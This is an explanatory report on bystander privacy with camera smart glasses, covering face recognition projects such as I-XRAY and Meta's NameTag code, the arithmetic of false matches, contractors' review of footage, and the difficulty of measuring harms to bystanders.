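# Bystander privacy and face recognition by smart glasses: why protections are hard to test outside the laboratory

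## What are camera glasses, and who counts as a bystander?

Smart glasses are computers worn as spectacles. Most of the popular models have a small camera and microphones, so the wearer can take photographs, record or livestream video, or ask an AI assistant about what is in front of them. Augmented reality (AR) headsets do much the same and add a display that overlays digital images on the wearer's view. The other people in view, called bystanders, have usually not agreed to any of this. Researchers study their situation under the term bystander privacy, and engineers have designed protections such as lights that show when the camera is running, software that blurs faces, and gestures that ask the camera to hide someone. It is hard to find out whether these protections work, because controlled tests are hardest to run where the protections matter most, such as in streets and cafés.

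### What the glasses sense, and where the data go

CNIL, the French data protection regulator, sorts smart glasses into four types in its *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium of G7 privacy authorities' views. Basic models play music and handle phone calls. Standard models add an AI assistant and often a camera. Augmented reality models also have a screen in the lens, and mixed reality models let virtual objects interact with the physical room. The standard type is the most common among consumers and is roughly what people mean by "camera glasses".

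*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 representative devices. Almost all had a camera, microphones and a motion sensor that tracks head movement. Microsoft's HoloLens 2, the Magic Leap headsets and Meta's research glasses, Project Aria, add eye-tracking and depth cameras, and the second Aria model also measures heart rate. Consumer glasses offer fewer sensors, at least to outside developers, who mainly get access to the camera, microphones and motion sensor. This matters for bystander protection because software that uses the wearer's gaze to determine whom to hide needs eye-tracking.

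A picture starts on the glasses and may pass by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi to the wearer's phone, and then to a company's servers. The processor in Ray-Ban Meta, the best-known consumer model, can run compact image and audio models on the glasses. Larger AI assistants, as Gao and colleagues describe them, rely on the phone or the servers. If the wearer asks what kind of tree is growing outside a café, a photograph that also shows the people sitting under it may be sent to a data centre. One reason for sending the work elsewhere is that the battery has to fit inside a spectacle frame. Ray-Ban Meta typically lasts nine hours, while Snap's Spectacles, which have to draw AR images, last 45 minutes. A privacy protection that runs all day on the glasses would drain the same small battery.

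People may also see the footage after it is uploaded. CNIL points to a growing number of reports that content moderators view intimate scenes from smart glasses, including nudity and people in bathrooms, probably without the wearer realising that a person is looking. It therefore matters where a protection acts. Blurring on the glasses hides a face from everyone who later receives the footage, whereas blurring on a server does not protect footage already stored on the phone.

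A phone can do nearly all of this too, but privacy authorities stress that glasses lack a visible cue. Someone who films with a phone normally holds it up, where people nearby can see it. Glasses are already on the face and point wherever the wearer looks, and manufacturers now favour designs that CNIL calls "intentionally indistinguishable from ordinary glasses". The difference is one of degree, since anybody can film secretly with a phone held at the chest. But hiding a phone takes effort, while filming with glasses is hard to notice without an added signal, which is why manufacturers fit a recording light.

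### From Google Glass to the present

Google announced Glass in April 2012 and delivered the first units, at $1,500 each, to selected buyers a year later. The device had a tiny display above the right eye. According to *Google Glass and Privacy*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, it could record audio, video and photographs, use GPS and connect to a smartphone. Google opened sales to the American public in 2014 and stopped them in January 2015, after a backlash over price and privacy, though versions for business lasted until 2023. Las Vegas casinos had banned the device, and the American film industry's trade bodies had banned it in cinemas. People were also already worried that wearers could use it to identify strangers. Google blocked face recognition apps on Glass, but in July 2013 the software entrepreneur Stephen Balaban bypassed this restriction by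 building his own operating system for the device.

Google Glass was easy for bystanders to notice. Duke University's *Now You See It Again* (2026) describes it as "very obviously a piece of technology attached to your face". Meta and EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban, instead made camera glasses that looked like sunglasses, starting with Ray-Ban Stories in 2021. The Ray-Ban Meta of 2023 had a 12-megapixel camera, live streaming and an AI assistant but no display. A version with a display followed in September 2025. Google is now returning to the market. *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair* (Izadi, 2026) presents its new glasses, which have frames by Warby Parker and Gentle Monster, a 12-megapixel camera and Google's assistant, Gemini. They go on sale on December 10, 2026, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*.

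The market research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped 8.7 million AI glasses worldwide in 2025, more than four times as many as in 2024, and that 7.4 million of them came from Meta (Cyprus Mail, *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market*, 2026). Omdia counted 4.2 million shipments in the first half of 2026, 127% more than a year earlier, including 3.4 million from Meta (EconoTimes, *AI Glasses Put Captions in View as Global Shipments Reach 4.2 Million*, 2026).

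The trend within the year is less clear. If 4.2 million is a rise of 127%, Omdia's figure for the first half of 2025 was about 1.9 million, which leaves nearly 7 million for the second half. The first half of 2026 was then a sharp drop, unless Omdia has since revised its counts. But in Counterpoint Research's *Global Smart Glasses Model Shipments Tracker H1 2026 Update* (2026), the market grew by 22% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. The firms define the product differently, which may explain some of the gap. Reuters also reported signs of a slower third quarter for Ray-Ban Meta, in KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*.

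Headsets are doing much worse. Shipments of headsets and display glasses, which Omdia counts separately, fell by 38.7% to 1.9 million in the first half of 2026, according to MacTech's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in the first half of 2026* (2026). A passer-by is therefore likely to encounter ordinary-looking glasses with a camera and no display, quite probably made by Meta.

### Wearer, bystander, subject

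A bystander is anyone other than the wearer who is within range of the device's sensors and has not agreed to be captured. A subject is a person the wearer is deliberately engaging with, and some protections leave subjects visible on purpose.

Suppose a woman wearing camera glasses sits down opposite a friend in a café and starts recording a video. She is the wearer and the friend is the subject. A man reading a newspaper behind the friend is a bystander. A student at the table behind the wearer is also a bystander, out of the camera's view but making a phone call that the microphones pick up. Ten seconds in, a waiter carrying a tray crosses the picture and becomes another bystander. At twenty-five seconds he stops at the table, and he becomes a subject when the wearer looks up and orders. By forty-five seconds he is on his way to the kitchen, still in the video but a bystander again.

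Software that hides bystanders and shows subjects has to detect quickly when a bystander becomes a subject and when a subject becomes a bystander again. If it is slow, it blurs a waiter while the wearer is talking to him, or leaves his face clear as he walks off.

Better timing would not change the fact that the waiter took an order but never agreed to anything. The definition of a subject depends on the wearer's attention, while the definition of a bystander depends on the other person's agreement, so at twenty-five seconds the waiter satisfies both. Sensors can pick up signs of attention, such as where the wearer's head is pointing or who is speaking, but they cannot pick up consent unless the person expresses it in a way the device can read. Any protection that relies on context alone therefore uses the wearer's attention as a stand-in for the other person's permission. Asking everyone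 is hardly an option either, and CNIL accepts that it can be "practically impossible" to get consent from people in the background of a recording.

Whether someone is a wearer or a subject also depends on which pair of glasses is meant. If the friend across the table is wearing camera glasses too, each woman is the wearer of one pair and the subject of the other.

### Finding a face and naming it

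Face detection locates any faces in an image without identifying the people. The usual output is a box around each face. This is enough for blurring, so Project Aria's EgoBlur model, which anonymises faces and licence plates, does not need to identify anyone. Face recognition compares a face with stored faces in order to name the person. A device can detect faces without being able to recognise them. By June 2026, however, Meta had begun shipping face recognition code, known as NameTag, for its glasses.

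To recognize a face, a model computes a list of numbers, called a face embedding, from the part of the image inside the box. Training makes the model produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. Real embeddings commonly contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the idea.

Say that a system has stored two named people. This set of stored faces is its gallery:

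- Maya: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- Jonas: (0, 0.6, 0.8)

The glasses now capture a woman in the café, and the model gives her face the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). To compare two embeddings, the system multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds the results. All three embeddings here are vectors of length 1, so this sum is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings.

- With Maya: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96
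- With Jonas: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48

Whether 0.96 is close enough depends on the similarity threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. At a threshold of 0.90, the system identifies the woman as Maya. At 0.97, it finds no match, even if she is Maya. At 0.40, both names count as matches.

If the woman is instead Maya's sister, who is not in the gallery, and the score is still 0.96, the system still answers "Maya" at a threshold of 0.90. This is a false match, and it cannot be distinguished from a true one by its score. A higher threshold gives fewer wrong names but more failures to recognise people who are in the gallery, so somebody has to choose where to set it.

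A larger gallery also makes false matches more likely. Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. A stranger who is not in a gallery of 1,000 faces then has about one chance in a thousand of being given someone else's name. With a gallery of a million faces, the chance is about 63% if the comparisons are independent, though the example of the sisters shows that they are not quite. But a system can never correctly name a person whose face is missing from its gallery. So whether glasses could identify someone depends at least as much on the gallery as on the camera.

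### Repeatable tests and lifelike ones

A test is reproducible to the extent that someone else who follows the same procedure gets the same result. A separate measure of its quality is ecological validity, the extent to which its conditions resemble those in which people will use the result.

Researchers could test a blurring system by staging the café scene with actors, fixed positions and lighting, and a waiter who always arrives at twenty-five seconds. If one pair of glasses then blurs the waiter late and another does not, the glasses are the likely cause, and a second laboratory can repeat the test to check. But the actors know about the camera, and real waiters don't follow marked paths. The researchers could instead go to a real café on a Saturday, where people lean across each other and the sunlight changes. If the system misses a face there, the failure is realistic, but nobody can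 recreate the same conditions to see whether a different device or threshold would have caught it.

Reproducibility and ecological validity are not strict opposites. A staged scene can be hard to reproduce because actors' performances drift. Testing in a real place does not guarantee ecological validity, which depends on how closely the study matches some intended use. Results from a quiet café at noon may apply well to other quiet cafés but poorly to a night bus. The choice of device also affects ecological validity. Gao and colleagues note that the headsets with the richest sensors are useful research platforms, but that their weight, power needs and cost can limit how closely studies represent everyday eyewear.

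Of the ten public smart-glasses datasets in the same survey, eight come with a benchmark, a fixed task and scoring method that lets different teams compare results. But some cover only a few settings. Aria Everyday Activities has 143 recordings, totalling 7.3 hours, from five indoor locations, and Aria Digital Twin has 200 sequences from two indoor scenes. Gao and colleagues conclude that long-term, privacy-sensitive and "in-the-wild" use remains underrepresented. These kinds of use include most of the situations in which a bystander would want protection.

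## Can camera glasses identify a stranger today?

Camera glasses can identify some strangers today. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Ray-Ban Meta glasses to services that anyone could find online and used them to name people they had never met. Meta does not offer this capability to its customers, but in early 2026 it added most of the necessary software to the glasses' phone app. It removed the software in June, a day after journalists reported it. The two cases make it fairly clear how glasses can name people, but neither the students nor Meta published an error rate, so the cases don't show how often the names would be right.

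### I-XRAY: from a video stream to a home address

The students' system, I-XRAY, used the glasses to supply the pictures and relied on other services for nearly everything else. Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’* quotes Nguyen explaining in the project's video that the glasses streamed to Instagram while a computer program monitored the stream. The program sent faces from the video to face search engines, including PimEyes.

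A face search engine accepts a photograph of a face and returns links to web pages with pictures of what appears to be the same person. The comparison works much as it did for Maya and Jonas, except that the gallery consists of photographs collected from the public web, so it can include people who have never heard of the company that runs it.

I-XRAY still had to get a name from the links, which might lead to a staff directory or a local newspaper's report on a charity run. It used a large language model to read the pages and work out who the person probably was, then looked the name up in public databases. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* describes the whole process as running automatically from a face to a name, then to a phone number and a home address.

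Each step can go wrong. The search engine may return a lookalike. The charity run photograph may show six people, and the language model may pick the wrong caption. The database may list four people with the same name in the same city. If, for illustration, each of these three steps is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73% of the time. An early mistake is not obvious from the result, because the wrong name still leads to somebody else's real address.

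I-XRAY worked on some people. According to WBUR (2025), a Boston radio station, Kashif Hoda was boarding a train at Harvard Square when a young man greeted him as if they knew each other and mentioned his work. The doors closed before Hoda could ask who the man was, and he found out a month later from the students' video. Xataka On's *Harvard Students Modified Ray-Ban Meta Glasses to Identify Strangers on the Street* reports that the video also includes two people the students had just met on public transport. Collins (2026) writes in *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me* that in several cases the students confirmed their findings by talking to the people they had identified, without telling them how they had done it.

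Those successes prove that the chain can work from end to end, but they don't give a success rate. That would require a count of everyone the students pointed the glasses at, including the people for whom the search found nothing. Three confirmed names would be alarming whether they came from four attempts or forty, but three out of forty would mean a much less reliable tool. The students had good reason to show successes in a video made to raise awareness, and a failed search would have given them nothing to say to the person in front of them.

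The location probably helped too. The students built I-XRAY at Harvard and tested it around campus, according to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, which hosted a talk by them. Students and academics tend to have profile pages, conference photographs and professional networking accounts that show their names. A retired bus driver who has never put a picture online is much harder to find this way. I-XRAY might therefore work well in Harvard Square and badly a few miles away.

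The students' way of checking their answers was also more reliable for names than for other details. If a stranger says yes when asked "Are you Kashif?", the name is right. But a polite person may go along with a vague claim to have met before, and few people on a train will correct a wrong former employer or an out-of-date address. A proper measurement would check each item separately against records that participants had supplied beforehand.

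Nguyen and Ardayfio did not release the software, but published instructions for removing oneself from the databases. The advice is sensible, but it requires bystanders to find every such service and ask each one to remove them. PimEyes objected to the project, and its director told Biometric Update that the students' accounts had been banned, though this doesn't stop other people from using the service. Collins points out that the glasses retailed for around $250 and that the identification tools were easily accessible online, so the obstacle for someone else would mostly be effort.

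### NameTag: face recognition on the wearer's phone

Outsiders added I-XRAY to Meta's glasses, but Meta was also developing its own face recognition for them, under the name NameTag, the New York Times reported in February 2026 from internal documents. An internal memo proposed launching it in a "dynamic political environment", when civil society groups would be busy with other concerns. US senators quoted the memo in a letter to Meta, which Senator Markey's office published. In April, 75 organisations signed a letter of protest.

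WIRED then reported on June 4 that the Meta AI app, installed on more than 50 million phones, had contained much of the system since January. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) summarises the findings. The number of phones is several times the number of glasses that Omdia's counts suggest Meta has shipped, so most of the phones were probably not paired with glasses. The code ran on the phone, not on the glasses.

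*Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (Buchodi, 2026) gives the fullest technical description. Buchodi, a security researcher, took apart the Android version of the app and found three models. The first (3.4 megabytes) finds faces in an image. The second crops each face and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth are in the positions the third model requires. The third (96 megabytes) turns the aligned face into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The app then uses cosine similarity to compare this embedding with those in a database on the phone, where each stored face is linked to a person's name.

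Buchodi ran the pipeline twice on a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault. The first time, the database was empty, and the app saved the cropped face and its embedding in a folder called NameTagsPending without showing an alert. Before the second run, Buchodi added one embedding to the database. The phone then displayed "Person recognized" followed by "Recognized Michel Foucault", and nothing new appeared in the folder.

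Buchodi's test showed that the parts worked together. The presence of face models alone would not prove this, since many apps detect faces to focus a camera. The test did not measure accuracy, because a false match was impossible with an empty gallery, and a gallery holding one face, loaded to be matched, could not show whether the app would confuse two people. To measure accuracy, Buchodi would have needed many faces and many photographs of each, taken in different conditions.

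For bystanders, the handling of unmatched faces matters more than the alert. A matched face left no copy in the pending folder, but an unmatched face left an unencrypted picture and embedding that survived a restart of the phone. In ordinary use, most unmatched faces would belong to strangers, so NameTag as built would have kept new biometric records of people it could not name. If a name for one of them later reached the phone, the app would have had what it needed to label a face seen days earlier, though nobody has shown that it ever did this.

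Accounts differ on how close NameTag was to being in use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, confirmed that the code was there by static analysis, which means reading a program without running it. It described the code as "present and active, though not yet exposed to consumers". Buchodi could not show that any of it was active for ordinary users. On a normal account, the controls did not appear, and the screen that the alert was meant to open did not exist. He started the recognition process himself by calling it directly with a test photograph. "Dormant" seems more accurate than "active". Static analysis can show that code is present and what it would do, but it is weak evidence about what runs on a customer's phone.

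EFF also relays a stronger result from another researcher, who added a face to the database by hand and found that the glasses detected that person when they came into view. That would be the closest thing to a live trial of NameTag. But the researcher had chosen and enrolled the face, and the result came without a count of successes and failures.

### What Meta said, and what it removed

Meta called the discovery evidence of "exploration". In a statement that Dupré quotes at length in *Meta Furious Over Bombshell Smart Glasses Revelation*, the company said that nothing had shipped to consumers, that it had made no final decision, and that "we are not building a central face database". Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said there was nothing to explain about how NameTag worked because "the feature does not exist". Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called WIRED's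 article "absolutely dishonest".

This dispute is partly about what counts as a feature. No customer could switch NameTag on, but its code had shipped to tens of millions of phones, and Buchodi had made it recognise a face. Bystanders had no way of knowing about the code or what it could do.

On June 5, the day after the report, Meta released a version of the app without the models, the alert or the storage folder. A menu label and a dead link to a recognised person's profile remained. EFF treated the removal as a victory but warned that it did not guarantee anything about the future. Meta would not tell WIRED whether it had planned the change before the report appeared. It also declined to say whether it had already built the database of face profiles, how long the app would keep the faces of unrecognised people, or whether those faces would ever be sent back to its servers.

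Since then Bosworth has described a narrower product. In an interview covered by Social Media Today, he said that people with brain injuries, who struggle to remember whom they are talking to, had asked for it. The glasses would recognise only someone who had met the wearer in person and introduced themselves, and the face data would stay encrypted on the wearer's own device. This is a good use, and the design would deal with much of the privacy problem if Meta kept to it. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), however, Meta's engineers had weighed two other versions, one that recognised people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms and another that could identify anyone with a public account on a service like Instagram.

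The code that Buchodi found fits the narrower versions better. One of its embeddings takes up 8,192 bytes. At one embedding per person, 500 contacts would need about 4 megabytes, while 100 million account holders would need over 800 gigabytes, more than most phones can store. But the database was in a system Meta uses to synchronise data between devices, in a section designed to receive its contents remotely. Buchodi did not see Meta send any identities to his test account. Still, Meta could have chosen which few thousand faces to put on each phone, so limited storage does little to guarantee that the feature would stay narrow.

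In late June, Schneier on Security's *Meta Is Testing Facial Recognition for Police and Military* (2026) described a separate prototype, developed with a Pentagon supplier. An officer's glasses would presumably search an official database of faces, so who could be named would not depend on the wearer's contacts or Instagram's privacy settings.

### Why the size of the gallery matters so much

The choice between contacts and the public is usually put as a question of privacy. It is also a question of arithmetic. Take the false match rate from the earlier example, one in a million comparisons, and call it p. If a gallery holds N people and the stranger is not one of them, the chance that the system gives the stranger at least one wrong name is

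1 − (1 − p)^N

This assumes that comparisons are independent and that the system reports anything above its threshold. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe I-XRAY, PimEyes or NameTag.

| People in the gallery | Chance of a wrong name for one stranger | Expected number of strangers wrongly named, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 632 |

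With the gallery of 500, a wearer who passes 1,000 strangers in a day would get a wrong name about once every two days. With the gallery of a million, the glasses would give a wrong name for most strangers. To produce as few wrong names with the larger gallery, the false match rate would have to fall to about one in two billion. A higher match threshold would lower the rate but cause more misses. Some face recognition products adjust their scores for the size of the gallery, which makes the same trade-off.

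Even at 0.05%, a substantial share of the names shown can be wrong. Suppose the wearer sees five of the 500 contacts that day and the glasses recognise 90% of them. On average, the glasses show 4.5 correct names and 0.5 wrong ones, so one name in ten is wrong. In a foreign city where the wearer knows nobody, every name shown is wrong. How far to trust an alert therefore depends on how many acquaintances are nearby, information the wearer may have but the software lacks.

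The weakest assumption is that comparisons are independent. A gallery of contacts contains the wearer's friends, and the wearer is more likely than most people to meet those friends' brothers and sisters, who are the most likely to be mistaken for them. Glasses may also photograph a passer-by dozens of times during one encounter, and every frame is another opportunity for a false match. Because the frames resemble each other, thirty frames carry more risk than one, but less than thirty times as much. A system could instead wait until several frames agreed, which would remove some accidental matches but would not stop it from mistaking a sister for the wearer's friend.

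### Laboratory accuracy and a glance in the street

The best-known measured error rates for face recognition come from NIST, the American standards agency. It tests one-to-many identification, which means searching a gallery for a face without being told whose it is. For their 2018 report on these tests, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka used 26.6 million portrait photographs, mostly police mugshots, of 12.3 million people. When the person was in a gallery of 12 million people, the most accurate algorithms failed to rank them first in fewer than 0.2% of searches. NIST has continued the tests, and the algorithms have since improved.

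A search through 12 million people can be so accurate, while the illustration above goes wrong with one million, because the two figures measure different things. A ranking test counts how often the right person comes top when that person is in the gallery. Somebody always comes top, even when the person being searched for is not in the gallery. NIST also measures how many people the algorithms miss at a threshold strict enough to leave most such strangers unnamed. That test is more relevant to glasses, because most people in a street will be missing from any gallery short of a universal one. A detective can also look through a list of candidates and reject them all, which a wearer who sees one name appear beside a face can't easily do.

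In a mugshot, the person faces the camera in decent light at a chosen distance. A rough calculation suggests how different a passing shot from camera glasses is. If the camera's picture is 3,000 pixels wide, as a 12-megapixel photograph might be, and its view is 2.4 metres wide for every metre of distance, a face 15 centimetres across is about 94 pixels wide at two metres and 19 at ten. If the glasses stream video only 720 pixels wide, the same face is about 22 pixels wide at two metres and fewer than five at ten. Foucault posed for Buchodi's portrait, and the whole image was 318 pixels wide.

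Besides distance, identification is harder because people in the street look down at their phones, wear hats and walk past at an angle, and the wearer's head moves as well. NIST's 2017 *Face In Video Evaluation* studied people who were not cooperating with the camera and found much higher error rates than for portraits. The rates depended heavily on how well the camera was placed. These conditions are closer than a mugshot to what camera glasses would face in a café, but the cameras in the study were fixed and carefully mounted, whereas a camera on glasses moves whenever the wearer turns their head.

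A direct test would use video from the glasses themselves, showing known people, some in the gallery and most not. Such recordings are awkward to share, and researchers who publish head-worn video often blur the faces first, using tools such as Project Aria's EgoBlur, which makes the video useless for measuring recognition. Consent would make the recordings lawful, but it could also distort the test, because participants would know that a camera is coming and may well look at it.

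The easiest person to identify is someone the wearer stops to talk to. During half a minute of face-to-face conversation at about a metre, the glasses can take many large, sharp, frontal pictures of the person's face and keep the best. Most of the people in the I-XRAY accounts were in a similar position, close to the wearer on a train or a platform. Someone crossing the far side of the square is harder to identify for now, but a better camera or a wearer who walked over would reduce that advantage.

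## Which harms to bystanders can be measured?

A wearer can harm a bystander without learning their name. He might film a woman on her lunch break and post the video, or his glasses might send the clip to a company whose contractors watch it. People who suspect they are being filmed may stop talking freely, even if the camera is off. Each of these harms has to be measured differently. The evidence so far consists mostly of known cases, and calculating a rate also requires the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened.

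We rarely know how often bystanders are exposed to camera glasses. The best-known figure is Omdia's estimate that Meta shipped about 7 million pairs in 2025, but shipments don't measure how much the glasses are used. A better measure would be encounters, counting the whole time one bystander is in view of one wearer as one encounter. If all 7 million pairs were worn for two hours a day and each wearer passed 30 people an hour, there would be 420 million encounters a day. At five people an hour, there would be 70 million. We can't tell from shipment figures which estimate is closer, and the camera would probably not be recording in most encounters.

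| Harm | What to count | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Bystanders whom a wearer names by means of the glasses | All encounters, including those in which a search finds nothing |
| Misidentification | Bystanders who get someone else's name | All encounters in which the software looks for a match |
| Covert filming and publication | People who don't know that a wearer is filming them, and people who appear online without having agreed | Everyone whom wearers film, and hours of recording |
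| Review or reuse by the manufacturer | Recognisable bystanders in footage that staff watch or that trains a model | All clips that reach the company |
| Changed behaviour | People who act differently because they suspect a camera | People in the same kind of place, with and without the glasses |

### Identification and misidentification

Laboratory tests can measure how often a system names people correctly, but not how often wearers use one to name strangers. The publicly documented cases involve only a handful of people, most of whom I-XRAY identified. PPC Land reports that Hamburg's data protection authority tested Meta's glasses and could not confirm that face recognition was active on them, though it found database structures that would support it. Meta's own software may therefore have named no strangers in ordinary use, while other people's software may have named many. A face search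 company could count the searches it receives, but it couldn't tell from a cropped face whether the picture came from glasses, a phone or a photo album.

Wrong names are easier to study in principle, because a researcher who knows who everyone is can count the mistakes. But even a reliable error rate for glasses would not measure harm, which depends on what the wearer does with the wrong name. Greeting Maya's sister as Maya is embarrassing, but attributing someone else's criminal record to her is much worse, and she may never learn why the conversation ended. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives examples of serious harm, including an arrest without corroborating evidence and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of poor-quality photos. Police and large companies tend to leave records of their mistakes, unlike a wearer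 who quietly avoids someone.

### Covert filming and publication

Filming and publication need to be counted separately, since most footage presumably never leaves the wearer's phone or the company's servers. Researchers can at least examine published videos. The University of Sydney (2026) describes research on 350 public Instagram videos from 2023 to 2026, which found a shift towards discreet filming from the wearer's point of view. The university also warns that commenters may work out a woman's name and location from her social media handle. A published video can thus lead to identification without face recognition, so adding up the five harms risks counting some people twice.

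Dividing 350 videos by 7 million pairs of glasses gives one video for every 20,000 pairs. That result is meaningless because 350 is only the number of videos the researchers analysed. To estimate a usable rate, researchers would need to take a random sample of everything that wearers post, then ask the people in the videos whether they had agreed. Meta makes the glasses and owns Instagram, so it is better placed than most to draw such a sample.

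In January a BBC investigation found dozens of male influencers covertly filming women with Ray-Ban Meta glasses, according to TechnoLlama, a blog on technology law. One of the women, a 21-year-old on her lunch break, appeared in a TikTok video that had 1.3 million views and displayed her phone number. The harm to her is serious, however common such cases turn out to be.

Some cases have reached the authorities. French prosecutors are investigating videos of women who did not know they were being filmed, and the German organisation HateAid has filed a complaint against Meta, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Smart glasses are covert recording devices* (2026). In Britain, a man reportedly pleaded guilty to voyeurism after using smart glasses to record sex with a woman without her explicit consent. Doughty Street Chambers, a group of barristers, cites press reports of the case and notes that they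 did not clearly confirm the brand of the glasses.

In Boston, witnesses told police that a man had recorded children at a spray pool with a phone and a pair of camera sunglasses. He has pleaded not guilty, and the prosecution has not proved the charges in court. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in face recognition, discussed the incident in Nature in October 2026, writing that such devices can subject bystanders to "intrusive surveillance without their knowledge or consent" (quoted in SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers*, 2026). If the witnesses are right, the incident is on record because people noticed the filming, and a similar incident that nobody noticed would be missing from the record.

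### What the contractors in Kenya saw

On February 27, 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation into who watches the footage from Meta's glasses, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. They had spoken to more than 30 employees of Sama, a Nairobi company that labelled images and video for Meta's AI, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Workers said they had watched people undress, use the toilet and have sex, and had seen bank card details. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies", one of them said, as quoted in Fortune (2026). The footage came from wearers who had opted into sharing data for AI training, but they could not consent for the other people in it.

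Meta says it filters what contractors receive, for instance by blurring faces, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors*. A former Meta employee told Svenska Dagbladet that the blurring is automatic. The Verge reported that, according to workers, it sometimes leaves faces visible.

Less than two months after the investigation appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 employees received redundancy notices, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people*. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, which Sama disputes. A Kenyan workers' organisation alleges that Meta ended the contract because staff had spoken out. SigmaLive's *Meta layoffs after smart glasses explicit footage claims* reports that Meta had not addressed that allegation.

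More than 30 interviews are decent evidence that contractors saw intimate footage, and Meta's answer about filtering does not contradict this. The interviews are poor evidence of how often it happened, which could be once a week or once an hour for a given worker. The accounts also mix harm to wearers with harm to bystanders. The bank card is probably the wearer's own, while the person undressing may be the wearer in front of a mirror or a partner who did not know the glasses were on.

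Numbers can also change meaning when a story is retold. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. According to the AI-generated summary in its entry on the affair, *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Lead to Worker Harm and Privacy Violations* (2026), over 1,100 workers reported exposure to graphic and private content. That figure appears to be the number of workers made redundant, not the number who reported exposure.

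Of the five harms, this is probably the easiest to measure properly, because the manufacturer should have the records. An auditor could draw 10,000 clips at random from those that reached reviewers, and count how many showed a recognisable bystander and how many showed someone undressed. Meta could supply the total number of clips and the hours of recording. British and Kenyan regulators have opened investigations, according to The Next Web, and a regulator could ask for such an audit. An American class action also challenges Meta's claims that it designed the glasses for privacy. The plaintiffs' side told Fortune (2026) in September that the amended complaint refers to bystanders it had heard from. It described them as "many people" but gave no number, and the allegations remain unproven.

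Reuse for AI training is harder to classify, because no one ever has to look at the clip. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) describes proposed changes to European data protection law that would recognise a company's "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training and remove the unconditional right to object. A company could count the bystanders in its training footage, but that would not show whether being included harms them.

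### Do people behave differently around the glasses?

Regulators expect the glasses to affect even people who have not been filmed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, warns in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that people may change their behaviour and act less spontaneously. CNIL fears that people would permanently censor themselves, which would threaten freedom of expression and assembly.

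These are plausible predictions. To test them, researchers could randomly assign people to sit near someone wearing either camera glasses or ordinary ones, then compare how long they stay and how freely they talk. The larger studies have instead asked people what they think or what they would do.

CNIL surveyed 2,128 adults online between January 22 and 29, 2026, using a sample meant to represent the French adult population, and 67% thought that smart glasses pose a risk to privacy. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the figure is a fairly precise estimate of opinion. The survey also predates the Swedish reports by a month, so the answers can't be a reaction to them. But the answers don't show how many people have been filmed, because someone can see a risk without ever having encountered the glasses, or see none despite having been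 filmed repeatedly.

In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked 525 people in mainland China more detailed questions. They treated 293 as bystanders and 232 as wearers, although "wearers" included potential buyers and fewer than a quarter had ever used camera glasses. The bystanders came from university mailing lists, and the wearers from enthusiast groups, brand communities and forums. More than 80% of participants had a bachelor's degree. Everyone read an introduction to the glasses and their recording light, then imagined six scenes: a street, a shopping mall, a meeting room, a hospital, a private party and a gym.

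On a seven-point scale, the bystanders' privacy concern averaged 5.07 and was highest in the gym (5.46) and the hospital (5.26). The wearers answered a slightly different question, how concerned they were about affecting bystanders, and averaged 4.59. The wearers rated recording as more reasonable than unreasonable in all six scenes, with ratings from 5.92 in the street to 4.17 in the gym.

The gap between what bystanders wanted and what wearers would offer is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. The researchers compared the two groups on ten items, such as face blurring, automatic deletion and knowing the purpose of a recording. Across all the scenes together, the groups differed significantly on only two, control over sharing and prior consent. In the gym the gap was larger, at 1.04 points for sharing and 0.81 for consent. Some of the gap may come from comparing people on university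 mailing lists with people who like the product enough to join a forum about it.

Between 65% and 90% of the bystanders, depending on the scene, said they would do something about the recording. The most common response was to avoid the camera (52% to 80%). Between 26% and 51% said they would ask the wearer to stop, and no more than 13% said they would complain to the authorities. The true figures are probably lower, because it is easier to confront an imaginary stranger than a real one. The bystanders in these scenes also knew about the recording, which people often don't in real life.

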